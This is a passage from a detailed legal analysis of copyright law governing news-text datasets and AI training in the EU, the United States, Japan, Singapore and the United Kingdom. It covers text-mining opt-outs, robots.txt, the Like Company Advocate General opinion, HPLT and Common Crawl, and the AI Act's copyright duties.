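The general exception applied only if nobody had validly opted out, and the two Hamburg courts differed on this point. To opt out under Article 4, an owner must reserve the use "expressly" and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. German law is worded more strictly, since a reservation for online works is valid only if it is machine-readable.

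The picture agency's terms were in plain English, which a simple crawler could not interpret. The regional court was inclined to accept them as a machine-readable reservation because modern AI systems can interpret ordinary language, though it did not need to decide the point. Kneschke could also cite the directive's recitals, which mention a website's terms and conditions as one place for such a reservation.

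The appeals court considered what technology could do in 2021, when LAION made the copy. Kneschke had not shown that software could then reliably find and interpret such a reservation, so the agency's terms did not count as a valid opt-out. Under this approach, the same wording could be valid in 2026 because the technology has improved. LAION's win therefore offers little reassurance to anyone building a dataset from news scraped today.

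Cornelißen reports that the Advocate General in *Like Company* similarly accepts that a reservation in the terms of use can be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it. The main question is how reliable that understanding must be. A language model can usually recognise a sentence such as "You may not use our articles to train AI". But newspapers' terms can be long or contradictory, or forbid "commercial reuse" without mentioning mining, and a model may misread them.

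A site's terms usually apply to all its articles, so builders can check them site by site. A collection of a million articles from 2,000 news sites would need about 2,000 checks, repeated when the terms change, and people could review the uncertain ones. Builders sometimes object that they cannot check the terms for millions of articles. That objection is stronger for a crawl of the whole web, which may include millions of sites.

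*AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code* (Gauci, 2025) presents the opt-out as an example of machines interpreting rules once written for human readers. This is difficult partly because publishers still write their terms for people. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system but calls for standard machine-readable reservations, so that publishers and developers know when a reservation is valid. Standard signals would help small newspapers as well as developers, because a newspaper could copy a tested setting instead of needing a lawyer to write one.

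### Opt-outs on news sites

The usual place for an opt-out is robots.txt, a small file in which a website tells crawlers which pages they may visit. A newspaper that wants to keep out OpenAI's training crawler might write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second line covers the whole site. Replacing the name with an asterisk would apply the rule to every crawler, including those that index the site for search engines.

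An Amsterdam court considered robots.txt files in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* on 30 October 2024. DPG Media and other Dutch news publishers had sued HowardsHome, a company that monitors news sites for business customers. The publishers' files disallowed several AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot. The court held that this did not reserve the publishers' rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler they had not named.

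Unlike the agency in Kneschke's case, the publishers had used a format that any crawler can read, but their instruction did not cover this defendant. If the Irish paper lists only GPTBot, a new builder with its own crawler could make the same argument. The result is hard on publishers, who cannot name a crawler they have never heard of. But Article 4 requires an express reservation, and a newspaper that lists four unwelcome companies may be willing to let everybody else mine its articles.

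The asterisk solves that problem, but it may also remove the newspaper from search results. Google offers a partial solution with Google-Extended, a name that publishers can list in robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for its Gemini models while staying in its search engine. According to Cornelißen, the Advocate General accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable ways to opt out, and thinks uniform standards would be ideal. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training, though this signal will not stop chatbots from fetching articles to answer questions.

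A common signal against "AI training" may leave dataset builders unsure whether it applies to them. A linguist who counts verbs is mining text but not training a model, and a builder who prepares text for others may not know how they will use it. The cautious reading is that a publisher who uses such a signal does not want its articles in a training set, whoever assembles it. A university that relies on Article 3 does not have to follow the signal, but a company that later downloads the university's file cannot use the university's exemption.

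### Opt-outs after the dataset is published

Suppose a company scraped the ferry report in 2024 and the newspaper first added an opt-out in 2026. The company's first copy met the condition under the Hamburg appeals court's approach, which looks at the time of copying. But a developer who downloads the dataset in 2027 makes a new copy and needs a legal basis for it.

The directive does not specify how an opt-out on the newspaper's site affects copies obtained elsewhere. The developer could argue that its crawler never visited the newspaper's site and that the dataset contained no warning against mining. The newspaper has the better textual argument, because the exception in Article 4 depends on whether the owner has reserved "the use of works", which suggests that the reservation covers the news article itself and not only the web page.

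If the newspaper is right, developers need to know where each sentence came from. They could find this in the Leipzig downloads, which list sources, but not in the shuffled News Crawl files. Removing sources makes articles harder to reconstruct, but it also makes opt-outs impossible to respect. One compromise is to keep the source newspaper's name and the collection date for each sentence but omit the article's URL, so that users can exclude a publisher without being able to regroup its sentences by article.

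Lawful access is uncertain at this stage too. If the builder had no right to publish the ferry sentence, the newspaper could argue that nobody has lawful access to it through the dataset. Szpunar's exclusion of obviously illegal sources would help the developer, since a university's corpus does not look like a pirate site. If the extracts are too short or too plain for copyright protection, the developer needs no exception.

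Builders and developers can reduce these problems by saving a dated copy of each site's terms and robots.txt file when they crawl it, because the robots.txt file may have changed by the time anybody sues.

### Why the training questions in Like Company were hypothetical

Higher courts have so far said little about AI training. The CJEU's first chance to rule on it came from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Budapest court referred four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. According to IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules music sampling and pastiche* (2026), the hearing lasted six hours. Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

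The Advocate General advised the CJEU not to answer the training questions, for two reasons given in the court's press release. First, there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, training a language model is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers.

The second reason was especially damaging for the publisher because, as Rijo reports, it had confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. Proof that Gemini had been trained on all of them would therefore not have helped. A publisher that owns its reporters' copyright could still bring a claim over training, since the reproduction right in copyright is not limited to online use.

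If the CJEU agrees, a company that trains on stored news articles will have to consider copyright but not Article 15. A host that posts those articles for download cannot assume the same reasoning applies to it.

Szpunar discussed the training questions anyway, in case the CJEU disagreed with him, but warned that he would sometimes give only a provisional view on these hypothetical matters. His remarks on training are therefore weaker guidance than his remarks on chatbot answers, which he considered necessary to the case.

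The Advocate General's opinion does not bind the CJEU. The judges began deliberating after he delivered it and had not ruled by early December 2026. On the day of the opinion, AFP's *IA* (2026) reported that a judgment was expected within about six months and that the judges follow such opinions in most cases. If they followed his advice to leave the training questions unanswered, dataset builders would have to wait for another case.

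### Why Article 4 would cover training

Szpunar first found that training involves copying. He considered training together with the stages before it, and the trained model separately. Because EU law counts even temporary copies as reproduction, a developer that stores the ferry report on a disk and loads it into memory needs permission or an exception.

After examining the wording, context and purpose of Article 4, he then advised that it generally provides that exception. The wording gives developers a good argument because training is an automated analysis of digital text, and the resulting weights record patterns and correlations. The information covered by the definition also "is not limited to" those examples.

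Google had argued similarly in Budapest. According to Bonadio and Guadamuz, whose article Google funded, the company denied that the chatbot's answers reproduced the articles or made them available, and said that even if they did, the mining exception or the exemption for temporary copies would apply. The Advocate General takes a narrower view, in which Article 4 generally covers training but does not excuse an answer that reproduces an article's wording.

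#### The three-step test

A use that fits the wording of an exception must also pass the Berne Convention's three-step test. It must be a special case, must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation, and must not unreasonably harm the owner. Directive 2019/790 applies this test to both mining exceptions.

Szpunar concluded that the test does not require a narrower reading of Article 4. Publishers can object that Article 4 fails the first step because an exception for anyone, for any purpose, is too broad to be a special case. Developers can reply that it allows only copying for automated analysis, and only on stated conditions.

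The second step is the most contested, because some developers already pay for news. The opinion accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, as recorded in the detailed index of its economic claims in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026). If selling articles for training is part of their normal exploitation, an exception that lets developers train on them without paying appears to conflict with it.

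But the loss of a possible fee cannot be enough on its own to defeat an exception, because owners could sell a licence for almost any use, including quotation. Article 4 also lets publishers opt out and then charge for licences. This reply to the lost-fee argument is convincing only if opting out works in practice. A newspaper whose plain-language terms don't count as an opt-out, or whose robots.txt named the wrong crawlers, has lost the fee without choosing to.

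On the third step, Schrepel lists two further points from the opinion that help developers: individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and copyright does not protect owners against competition as such. The transaction costs would be high for a dataset of a million articles from thousands of newspapers. Even if a licence for each sentence cost only one cent, the minute of someone's time needed to arrange it would cost far more.

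A sentence dataset could fail the test even if training passes it. The test applies to each exception separately, and Article 4 covers copying that the public never sees. A builder who posts the text gives readers and competing services something they can use directly, so the reasons for allowing private analysis do not necessarily apply. Shuffling and sampling reduce the resulting harm, but the builder would still first need an exception that allows publication.

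### Training outside the EU

Many developers train their models in the United States, where American law governs the copies they make. An Irish newspaper's opt-out excludes its articles from an EU copyright exception, so it does not by itself forbid copying in a country whose law has no opt-out provision.

Szpunar treats protection against foreign training as one of the hypothetical questions. He is clearer about chatbot answers. He finds that Article 15 can govern the disputed use without breaching the principle of territoriality. Gemini gave its answers to users in the EU, regardless of where Google had trained it.

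An American dataset builder who crawls and stores the text in the United States would look first to fair use. A French company that downloads the dataset makes a new copy in France, so it has to satisfy Article 3 or 4 unless the sentences are unprotected. A developer that sells its model in the EU also has duties under the AI Act, wherever it trained the model.

### Objections from scholars and publishers

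Scholars have disagreed about the law on training since well before the opinion. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) also argues that training may involve reproduction, and that offering a model's output to the public may be a separate act of communication. Verfassungsblog (2025) noted that training without a licence is generally illegal unless an exemption applies, and that scholars were still debating whether the mining exceptions apply.

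Dornis and Stober (2024), a lawyer and a computer scientist, made one of the fullest arguments against them in *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle*, a study written for Initiative Urheberrecht, the authors' and performers' alliance. They argue that mining extracts information from texts, while generative training also uses the way authors express themselves. A program that learns from the ferry sentence that nine people were aboard takes a fact, whereas a model that learns to write "limped out of harbour" takes something from the reporter's style.

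This distinction is partly persuasive, because a model could not write fluent news without learning from reporters' phrasing. But ordinary text mining studies phrasing too. Linguists, for example, mine newspapers to learn how people use verbs, and nobody suggests that the exception excludes them. Copyright also does not protect general style. The objection is strongest where a model retains a particular writer's sentence and can repeat it.

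In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that the mining exception could cover copies made to prepare training data, but not the lyrics that the models had memorised and could reproduce. This was a first-instance ruling, and well-known lyrics are much easier to memorise than a local news report about a ferry. A model could still memorise a news sentence that appeared on a hundred websites, which is another reason for dataset builders to remove duplicates.

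Szpunar begins his opinion by summarising a more practical complaint from press publishers. They say that AI companies take articles from their websites without consent or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles, which could threaten the publishers' survival. Replacement is mainly a problem with chatbots. A university's file of shuffled sentences does not replace a news site, although it may reduce what publishers can charge for training text.

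Schrepel questions whether publishers can protect themselves as well as the opinion assumes. He counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. One is that publishers have a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news. Yet the opinion also accepts that blocking crawlers may affect a site's place in search results, and a newspaper that depends on search traffic cannot easily take that risk. Schrepel points out that a claim without a source is not necessarily wrong. His criticism also applies more to chatbots than to training, where publishers can use Google-Extended to refuse without leaving Google's search engine.

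By contrast, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, warned the CJEU against a rash decision that would push Europe towards a "licensing economy". The Society's opinions represent a majority of its members, and no interested party funds it. It argues that people would then get AI as a service from mostly non-European multinationals, and that the problems of creators' consent and revenue sharing would remain unsolved. A large company can pay thousands of newspapers, but a linguistics department usually cannot, as Bednarek found with much smaller collections.

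Biga makes a related, more economic argument. Easier access to training data reduces the direct benefits to its owners, so no rule can maximise both, and copyright can still protect creators when a model produces its output. Meta's funding is a reason to read the conclusion with care, but the trade-off is real. The argument also depends on owners being able to detect infringing output, which is difficult for a newspaper that cannot see chatbot users' conversations.

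The separation between training and output is disputed. After the March hearing, Guadamuz called one of the Advocate General's lines of questioning "particularly problematic" in *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, on TechnoLlama. Guadamuz also co-wrote the article that Google funded. The opinion ultimately analysed training and answers separately and reached different results for each.

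### Chatbot answers and close paraphrase

The chatbot part of the opinion matters to dataset builders because it addresses how much of an article someone may show the public. In Szpunar's view, the press publishers' right applies when Gemini fetches a news article to answer a question, because fetching, unlike training, is an online use.

He asks whether an answer follows the article's expression so closely that it replaces the original, and proposes no word limit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, unlawful access, such as getting around a paywall, can also infringe. The making-available right generally applies when the article's expression is "systematically" recognisable in answers to users who ask about the article.

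The publisher's example illustrates the difference between an article's subject and its expression. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the report about the singer and the dolphins, it described a pool 25 metres long and mentioned critics of the plan, none of which was in the article, according to Rijo. Szpunar thought this answer probably did not infringe. An invented summary may mislead readers, but it does not copy the reporter's expression.

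The test matters to dataset builders who are thinking of replacing news sentences with paraphrases. Changing "limped out of harbour" to "hobbled out of port" keeps the reporter's image and sentence structure, whereas "A ferry with nine people on board left on Tuesday" keeps only the facts. The factual version is much safer, even though it is longer than many extracts that a seven-word limit would forbid. However, it is useless to a linguist studying how reporters write.

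Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. Rijo reports that the opinion rejects this argument. Builders of scraped datasets often make the same assumption about free news sites. Article 4 may let them mine the text without consent if there is no opt-out, but the lack of a paywall is not a licence to publish it.

The provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures against them. The opinion does not specify those measures, but Cornelißen suggests instructions that discourage quotation, comparison with the original article, and limits on the length of copied passages. A length limit would be evidence that the provider had taken care, but a court would still have to ask whether the passage was recognisable and spared the user a visit to the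 newspaper's website.

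## HPLT and the choice of a rule when countries differ

A dataset builder who posts one file for the whole world cannot adjust it for each country, as a chatbot provider can with its answers, so the same sentences have to satisfy many countries' laws at once.

HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies) shows how hard this is, because it publishes whole documents of any length. The EU funded the academic project from 2022 to 2025. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's third release, which has about 30 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in nearly 200 languages. Anyone can download it.

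### Where HPLT's text comes from

HPLT reused existing web crawls rather than crawling news sites itself. It took about 3.3 petabytes of web pages that the Internet Archive, an American digital library, had crawled between 2012 and 2020, and added 57 Common Crawl snapshots of the web dated 2014 to 2025. Software then extracted the text, identified its language, removed duplicates and labelled each document by type and quality.

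Oepen and colleagues report that narrative text, especially news reports, tends to be the most common type in the HPLT data, although sales text often matches or exceeds it in the larger European languages. In a small language, one newsroom can be a major source. According to the University of the Faroe Islands' *HPLT*, the Faroese national broadcaster's site supplied 6,600 documents, more than any other source except Wikipedia and one other site.

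Common Crawl is an American non-profit that has archived the public web since 2007 and gives the data away. It collects several billion pages a month. Common Crawl warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that users generally cannot republish the data unless fair use allows it. HPLT republishes the text in Europe, where there is no fair use defence. Common Crawl seems unlikely to object, since Oepen and colleagues list it among their affiliations, but it does not own the newspapers' articles.

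Publishers also dispute how Common Crawl obtained some of its text. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found that the archive contains millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied that its crawler does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls.

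Some paywalls send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a script that hides it, so a crawler that does not run the script receives the full text. Whether this counts as lawful access is unsettled, and the answer affects everyone who later relies on a copyright exception that requires lawful access.

### What the licence gives a user

In its data licence, HPLT (2023) claims no ownership of the text and puts only "the actual packaging" under CC0. Users are responsible for complying with the law. In the third release, HPLT similarly neither claims nor grants rights in the text, and gives up its rights in the metadata and annotations.

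A company that downloads HPLT can therefore reuse the language labels, quality scores and file structure without asking or crediting the project. It can also trace each document to its crawl and see when the crawler downloaded the page, as *DHPLT* (2026) explains. That date helps the company check whether a newspaper had opted out by then.

The licence does not give the company permission to copy any news sentence, or guarantee that HPLT had the right to publish the text. Oepen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the archived material is expressly copyrighted, or carries terms not meant to allow redistribution or training. The Internet Archive agreed that HPLT could distribute language resources made from its crawls, but its consent cannot replace a newspaper's. In a project presentation, HPLT (2024) called copyright a "much bigger problem" than privacy.

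HPLT's licence describes the legal position more accurately than Common Voice's CC0 label does, but later users can easily overlook the distinction. *DHPLT*, a collection built from HPLT to study how words change meaning, describes all of HPLT's datasets as CC0. A developer who reads only that description could conclude that the news articles are free to use.

*GlotCC* (2024), another multilingual corpus, also separates the two layers, putting its metadata under CC0 and the dataset itself under Common Crawl's terms of use. This makes the limit of the CC0 license harder to overlook, although Common Crawl's terms cannot license the articles either. Dataset builders could also repeat the warning in the data files, since people often copy a file without its download page.

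### Takedown on notice

A publisher that finds its articles in HPLT can ask the project to remove them. It has to identify itself, the work and the exact material, which is hard for a small newspaper because the release is about 50 terabytes. HPLT promises to act on legitimate requests by removing the affected sources "from the next release", which leaves the current files unchanged.

Oepen and colleagues describe the planned HPLT 4.0 as the fourth and final release of single-language text. Once it is out, a promise that applies from the next release will have little effect unless HPLT also edits its existing files.

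Removing text after a complaint does not make its earlier publication lawful. EU and American law protect some services that store other people's uploads and act on complaints. HPLT selected and processed the text itself, so it would struggle to claim this protection as a passive host. A working complaints address may still persuade a publisher not to sue.

HPLT also filters text before publishing it. For pages from the Internet Archive, it gathers every version of a site's robots.txt file saved during a crawl, which may span several years. If any version blocked a page, HPLT leaves the page out. This rule is generous to publishers, but the crawls ended in 2020, before most newspapers thought about AI training. If a newspaper first opted out in 2024, the filter will not remove an article that the Internet Archive saved in 2018.

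Skrenta explains that Common Crawl stores pages in archive files that it cannot edit without breaking their integrity. When a publisher complains, Common Crawl leaves the site out of later crawls and hides the site's addresses in the search tools. The older files still hold the articles, and Skrenta acknowledges that an empty search result does not confirm deletion.

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) began publishing a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many users of its data did not know about them. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that one entry covers more than 900 news sites. As an easy precaution, anyone who downloads HPLT can delete documents from the listed sites before training.

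In April 2026 a trade association pressed Common Crawl to honour removal requests from 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC (Bloomberg Law, *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI*, 2026). In June another association, Digital Content Next, demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it held. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reports the association's argument that copyright is not an opt-out system. That is right as a general rule, since publishers keep their rights without having to object in advance. The EU's general mining exception departs from this rule, and in the United States the dispute would depend on fair use.

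### Mining laws outside the EU

Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom each have a copyright exception for computer analysis, and none lets owners opt out. They differ most on whether a dataset builder may share the copies.

| | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore, section 244 | United Kingdom, section 29A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Lawful access | Not required | Required | Required |
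| Passing copies to others | Allowed if needed for analysis | Only to verify results or for joint research | Only with the owner's permission |
| Contract terms that forbid the analysis | Not addressed | Void | Unenforceable |

#### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act covers uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses. One example is data analysis, which the statute defines as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing information about elements such as language, sound or images from a large body of material.

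The exception permits such uses "in any way". Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that this can include annotating works and supplying them to third parties. Unlike the EU mining exceptions, Japan's therefore gives builders a possible legal basis for publishing a dataset as well as making it.

Ota and Sasaki (2025), in the law-firm newsletter *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*, read the exception even more broadly. In their view, it can cover text obtained by bypassing a paywall or downloaded from an obviously illegal site. They repeat a Japanese scholar's description of Japan as a "machine learning paradise".

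A file of sentences for training fits the exception well, but a website where people read the same sentences for their content does not. The exception also does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, repeats the government's example of someone using, without permission, a database that is sold for AI training.

The Japanese government's March 2024 guidance, which Ueno discusses in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, extends that concern to a site that blocks AI crawlers and appears likely to sell such a database later. An opt-out does not automatically restrict analysis in Japan, but it could help a newspaper show that it plans to license its text.

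Article 47-5 allows a search or analysis service to display a minor part of a work alongside its results. The law sets no word limit, and whether a part is minor depends on factors such as its length and its share of the whole. A search page that shows ten words on either side of "ferry" would be a typical candidate for this exception.

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (2025) points out that, under the implementing regulations, a service cannot rely on this provision if the site's robots.txt prohibits collection. A Japanese newspaper can therefore use robots.txt to stop a service from displaying a short extract, even though this does not by itself stop a developer from training on the whole article.

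#### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

Three Japanese newspapers have sued Perplexity, an American company whose service searches the web and writes answers from what it finds. Yomiuri sued in Tokyo in August 2025 and claimed ¥2.168 billion. Ota and Sasaki report that Yomiuri multiplied 119,467 articles by ¥16,500 each, which comes to ¥1.97 billion. The claim is 10% higher than that, probably to cover legal costs.

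Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity later that month for ¥2.2 billion each and asked the court to order it to stop using their articles. They allege that it ignored their robots.txt files and used articles reserved for Nikkei's paying subscribers. They also sued under unfair competition law because some of Perplexity's answers named the newspapers as sources for false information.

Perplexity disputes the claims, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The cases could clarify how much text counts as minor but are less likely to settle what a dataset builder may do with a training file that nobody reads.

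Like American statutory damages, Yomiuri's calculation depends on the number of articles, not on how many words of each appeared in an answer.

Japanese courts do protect ordinary news reports from being copied for people to read. In February 2026, a court ordered a railway company to pay the Kyodo news agency ¥873,000 (Courts of Japan, 2026). The company had used its intranet to show employees images of newspaper articles based on Kyodo's reports.

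Japan may also ask developers to disclose more. In the minutes of the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026), a government panel considers a draft "principle code" for AI and intellectual property, with examples of what developers would disclose in summary.

#### Singapore

Singapore's exception expressly covers using a work as an example to improve a computer program, so it fits AI training more clearly than the EU definition of mining does. Companies can use it, and newspapers cannot opt out.

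Developers must have lawful access to the copy they start from. Ota and Sasaki say access is not lawful when someone gets round a paywall or breaks a database's terms of use. However, a term that merely forbids the permitted analysis is void, so breaking such a term does not make access unlawful.

Singapore also lets a dataset builder share copies with people who check the results or take part in joint research. That would cover a corpus shared among partner universities, but not HPLT's public download page.

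#### The United Kingdom

The British exception, in section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers only non-commercial research. A British university may copy a news site it can lawfully read to count how reporters use "limped". It may not give those copies to anyone else without the owner's permission, so the exception helps little with releasing a dataset.

In December 2024 the government proposed an exception like the EU's, which would be open to companies but let rightsholders opt out. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against the proposal, and ministers backed away from it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the existing exception unchanged but required the government to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI by March 2026. Section 29A remains the rule for builders to plan around until Parliament changes it.

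British law may do little to restrict training done abroad. In November 2025 the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the photographs used to train it. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty later received permission to appeal.

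### Copyright duties under the EU AI Act

A developer could try to avoid European opt-outs by training in Japan and then selling the model in Europe. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act aims to remove that advantage. It gives providers of general-purpose AI models two duties related to copyright:

- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs made under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive.
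- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

According to the recitals, the policy duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. Both duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not remove either duty.

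The AI Act sets conditions for selling a model, and the European Commission enforces them. It does not turn training in Japan into copyright infringement in Hungary, and a newspaper still needs a copyright claim to get damages. The Act's recitals cannot change the scope of copyright by themselves, so lawyers disagree about how much a provider must do about copies it made lawfully abroad.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers commits signatories to follow robots.txt when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. This commitment does not clearly cover a company that downloads a finished corpus such as HPLT. The Act is broader, because it requires a policy for respecting opt-outs without limiting it to crawling. It is therefore safer to check a downloaded corpus against current opt-outs.

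The public summary may not help a small publisher much. In the Commission's template, providers are meant to name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most. A developer that used HPLT might name the corpus without listing the Hungarian newspapers in it.

HPLT has no such duties as a dataset builder, and its test models are probably too small to bring it under the rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a text-generating model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. HPLT's test models have 2.15 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens, then by six. This gives about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly an eightieth of the threshold.

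### A Hungarian sentence in three countries

Suppose a Hungarian news site publishes a report in March 2026 about a ferry on Lake Balaton. One sentence in the report is twenty words long and contains an unusual image. The site has a valid machine-readable opt-out, and its publisher also owns the reporter's copyright.

An American dataset builder ignores the opt-out and crawls the page in Virginia. A German university adds the sentence to a public corpus. A company downloads the corpus in Japan, trains a chatbot on it and sells the chatbot in Europe.

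| Step | Main rule | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling in the United States | Fair use; no statutory opt-out | No ruling covers a public dataset of news sentences |
| Copying to a German server | A research organisation can copy despite the opt-out; a company cannot | Whether the American file gives the university lawful access |
| Posting the corpus from Germany | The mining exceptions do not cover publication | Whether the sentence is original, and whether the press publishers' right binds a free university service |
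| Training in Japan | Article 30-4 allows analysis despite the opt-out | Whether the training would unreasonably harm a market for the site's text |
| Selling the model in the EU | The AI Act requires a policy for respecting opt-outs | How far this covers text from a finished dataset |
| Repeating the sentence to a user in Hungary | Hungarian copyright and the press publishers' right apply | Whether the answer takes protected wording |

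The crawl is hard to challenge from Hungary because the builder made the copy in Virginia. The publisher could sue in the United States and, unlike an American publisher, would not have to register the article first. Without timely registration, however, it could not claim the fixed minimum damages. A lawsuit over one sentence would cost far more than the publisher could recover.

Posting the corpus is the hardest step to defend, because the mining exceptions do not cover it if the sentence is original. The publisher may not have to sue in Germany, because the CJEU held in *Pinckney* (2013) that a court can hear an online copyright claim over damage in its own country if people there can access the material. A Hungarian court could therefore hear a claim over the harm in Hungary.

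Training in Japan is probably lawful even if the German university infringed copyright, because Article 30-4 does not require lawful access. Japanese law would probably govern the training. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* lists factors that make Japanese law more likely to apply, including running the collection program on a server in Japan.

The result would be different if the training took place in another country. In Singapore, the company would have to show that it had lawful access to the German file, so the university's mistake could cause legal problems for the company too. In the United Kingdom, the company could not use section 29A because it is training for a commercial purpose.

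Cutting the extract to three common words would almost certainly solve the publication problem in Germany but would make little difference to the crawl in Virginia or the training in Japan.

### What each strategy costs

#### Following the strictest law

A dataset builder could publish only text that is free to reuse in every country. Common Voice took this approach when it refused to rely on Thailand's exemption for daily news. Users get simple terms and can repeat one another's experiments on the same sentences. The main drawback is that the rule excludes nearly all current news, even in countries that would allow its use.

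No country has the strictest law on every point. The United Kingdom excludes companies from mining but gives researchers an exception that publishers cannot opt out of. The EU lets companies mine unless the publisher opts out. A dataset builder who wants to comply with every country's law has to combine the strictest conditions: non-commercial purpose, lawful access, no publisher opt-out and no protected text in the published file. A cautious review would leave few recent news sentences.

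#### Working where the law is mildest

Common Crawl operates in the United States and relies on fair use, the strategy that gives the widest coverage. Its archive files are fixed, so researchers can return to exactly the same pages. This would become harder if publishers forced Common Crawl to delete old files.

The builder's location protects only the builder's own acts, not the copies that users make in other countries. A clause choosing American law in the data provider's terms does not solve this, because it governs only the contract between the provider and the user and cannot bind a newspaper that never signed it. Some builders have thought otherwise. In a 2017 mailing-list discussion, *Fair use (US) and CC-BY-NC*, one argued that such a clause lets Europeans rely on fair use.

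Biga warns that strict European rules could drive AI companies to more permissive countries. He estimates that opt-outs will cost the EU €258 billion in potential output by 2035, compared with an unrestricted exception. The figure depends on long-range forecasts of AI's economic benefits, and Meta funded the study. Companies that move are still subject to the AI Act if they sell their models in Europe.

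#### Releasing only links or construction details

For *CommonCOW*, Schäfer (2016) built very large corpora from Common Crawl but concluded that European law did not allow him to redistribute the text. He released his annotations separately, in a format that lets users rebuild the full corpora on their own computers.

CommonCOW has users rebuild the corpus from Common Crawl's old files. This keeps almost all the coverage, since the builder does not have to leave out protected articles, but each user needs computing power and a legal basis for the copies. The method is more reliable than a list of links to live news sites, but it depends on Common Crawl keeping its old files unchanged, which publishers now want to stop.

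A team without such an archive can publish its method instead. Bednarek suggests recording the search terms, newspapers, dates, article types and treatment of duplicates, and adding headlines and authors to the list of articles. Another team could then assemble a similar corpus, but probably not an identical one.

#### Restricting access to researchers

OSCAR, another multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, requires users to obtain access through the dataset platform Hugging Face, according to *SomaliWeb v1* (2026). Restricting access can allow a corpus to keep whole articles and let approved researchers check each other's results on the same files. But companies and independent researchers may lose access, and outsiders cannot easily verify published findings.

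A login form that anyone can fill in would probably not satisfy Germany's research exception. The Mannheim institute's stricter rules for 20cbt fit the exception much better, but they prevent anyone from using that file to repeat the study ten years later, unless the institute supplies it again on a new legal basis.

#### Buying licences

The New York Times Annotated Corpus contains more than 1.8 million articles published between 1987 and 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium, an American organisation that distributes language data, supplies it under an agreement with the newspaper. Researchers who accept the terms all get the same complete articles, which makes their experiments easier to reproduce.

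The coverage is limited to one newspaper in one language, with no articles after 2007. A builder who wanted thousands of local papers would need many separate agreements. The licence also has to permit the planned use, since permission to study articles does not automatically include permission to publish them or train a commercial model. But a licence that includes those rights can cover many countries at once, because the owner's consent does not depend on a local exception.

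#### Using only open text

The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a collection for training Dutch language models, includes text from Common Crawl pages whose code contains a Creative Commons licence. The program that finds these pages examines the structure of each one, because a simple search for the licence's web address can find a link that applies to something else. Both the resulting text and the software are public, so other teams can repeat the process.

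Open text is scarce. *C4Corpus* (2016), an earlier project of the same kind, found 12 million suitable pages in a crawl of about 2 billion addresses, or 0.6%. Collections that add old books, government documents and other open sources can be much larger. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains about two trillion tokens, roughly a fifteenth of HPLT's total. But old books and official records are not examples of how local reporters write today.

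Licence labels can also be wrong or incomplete. A news site may put a Creative Commons notice at the bottom of every page, including pages with agency stories it cannot license. Licence conditions differ, so dataset builders have to keep each document's licence with its text.

#### Choosing among them

The strategy should depend more on who will use the corpus than on where its builder is located. A corpus for companies in many countries needs open text or broad licences, because no mining exception outside Japan comes close to covering a public release, and Japanese law cannot protect a company that copies the file elsewhere. A research consortium can restrict access to its corpus and so keep much more news in it.

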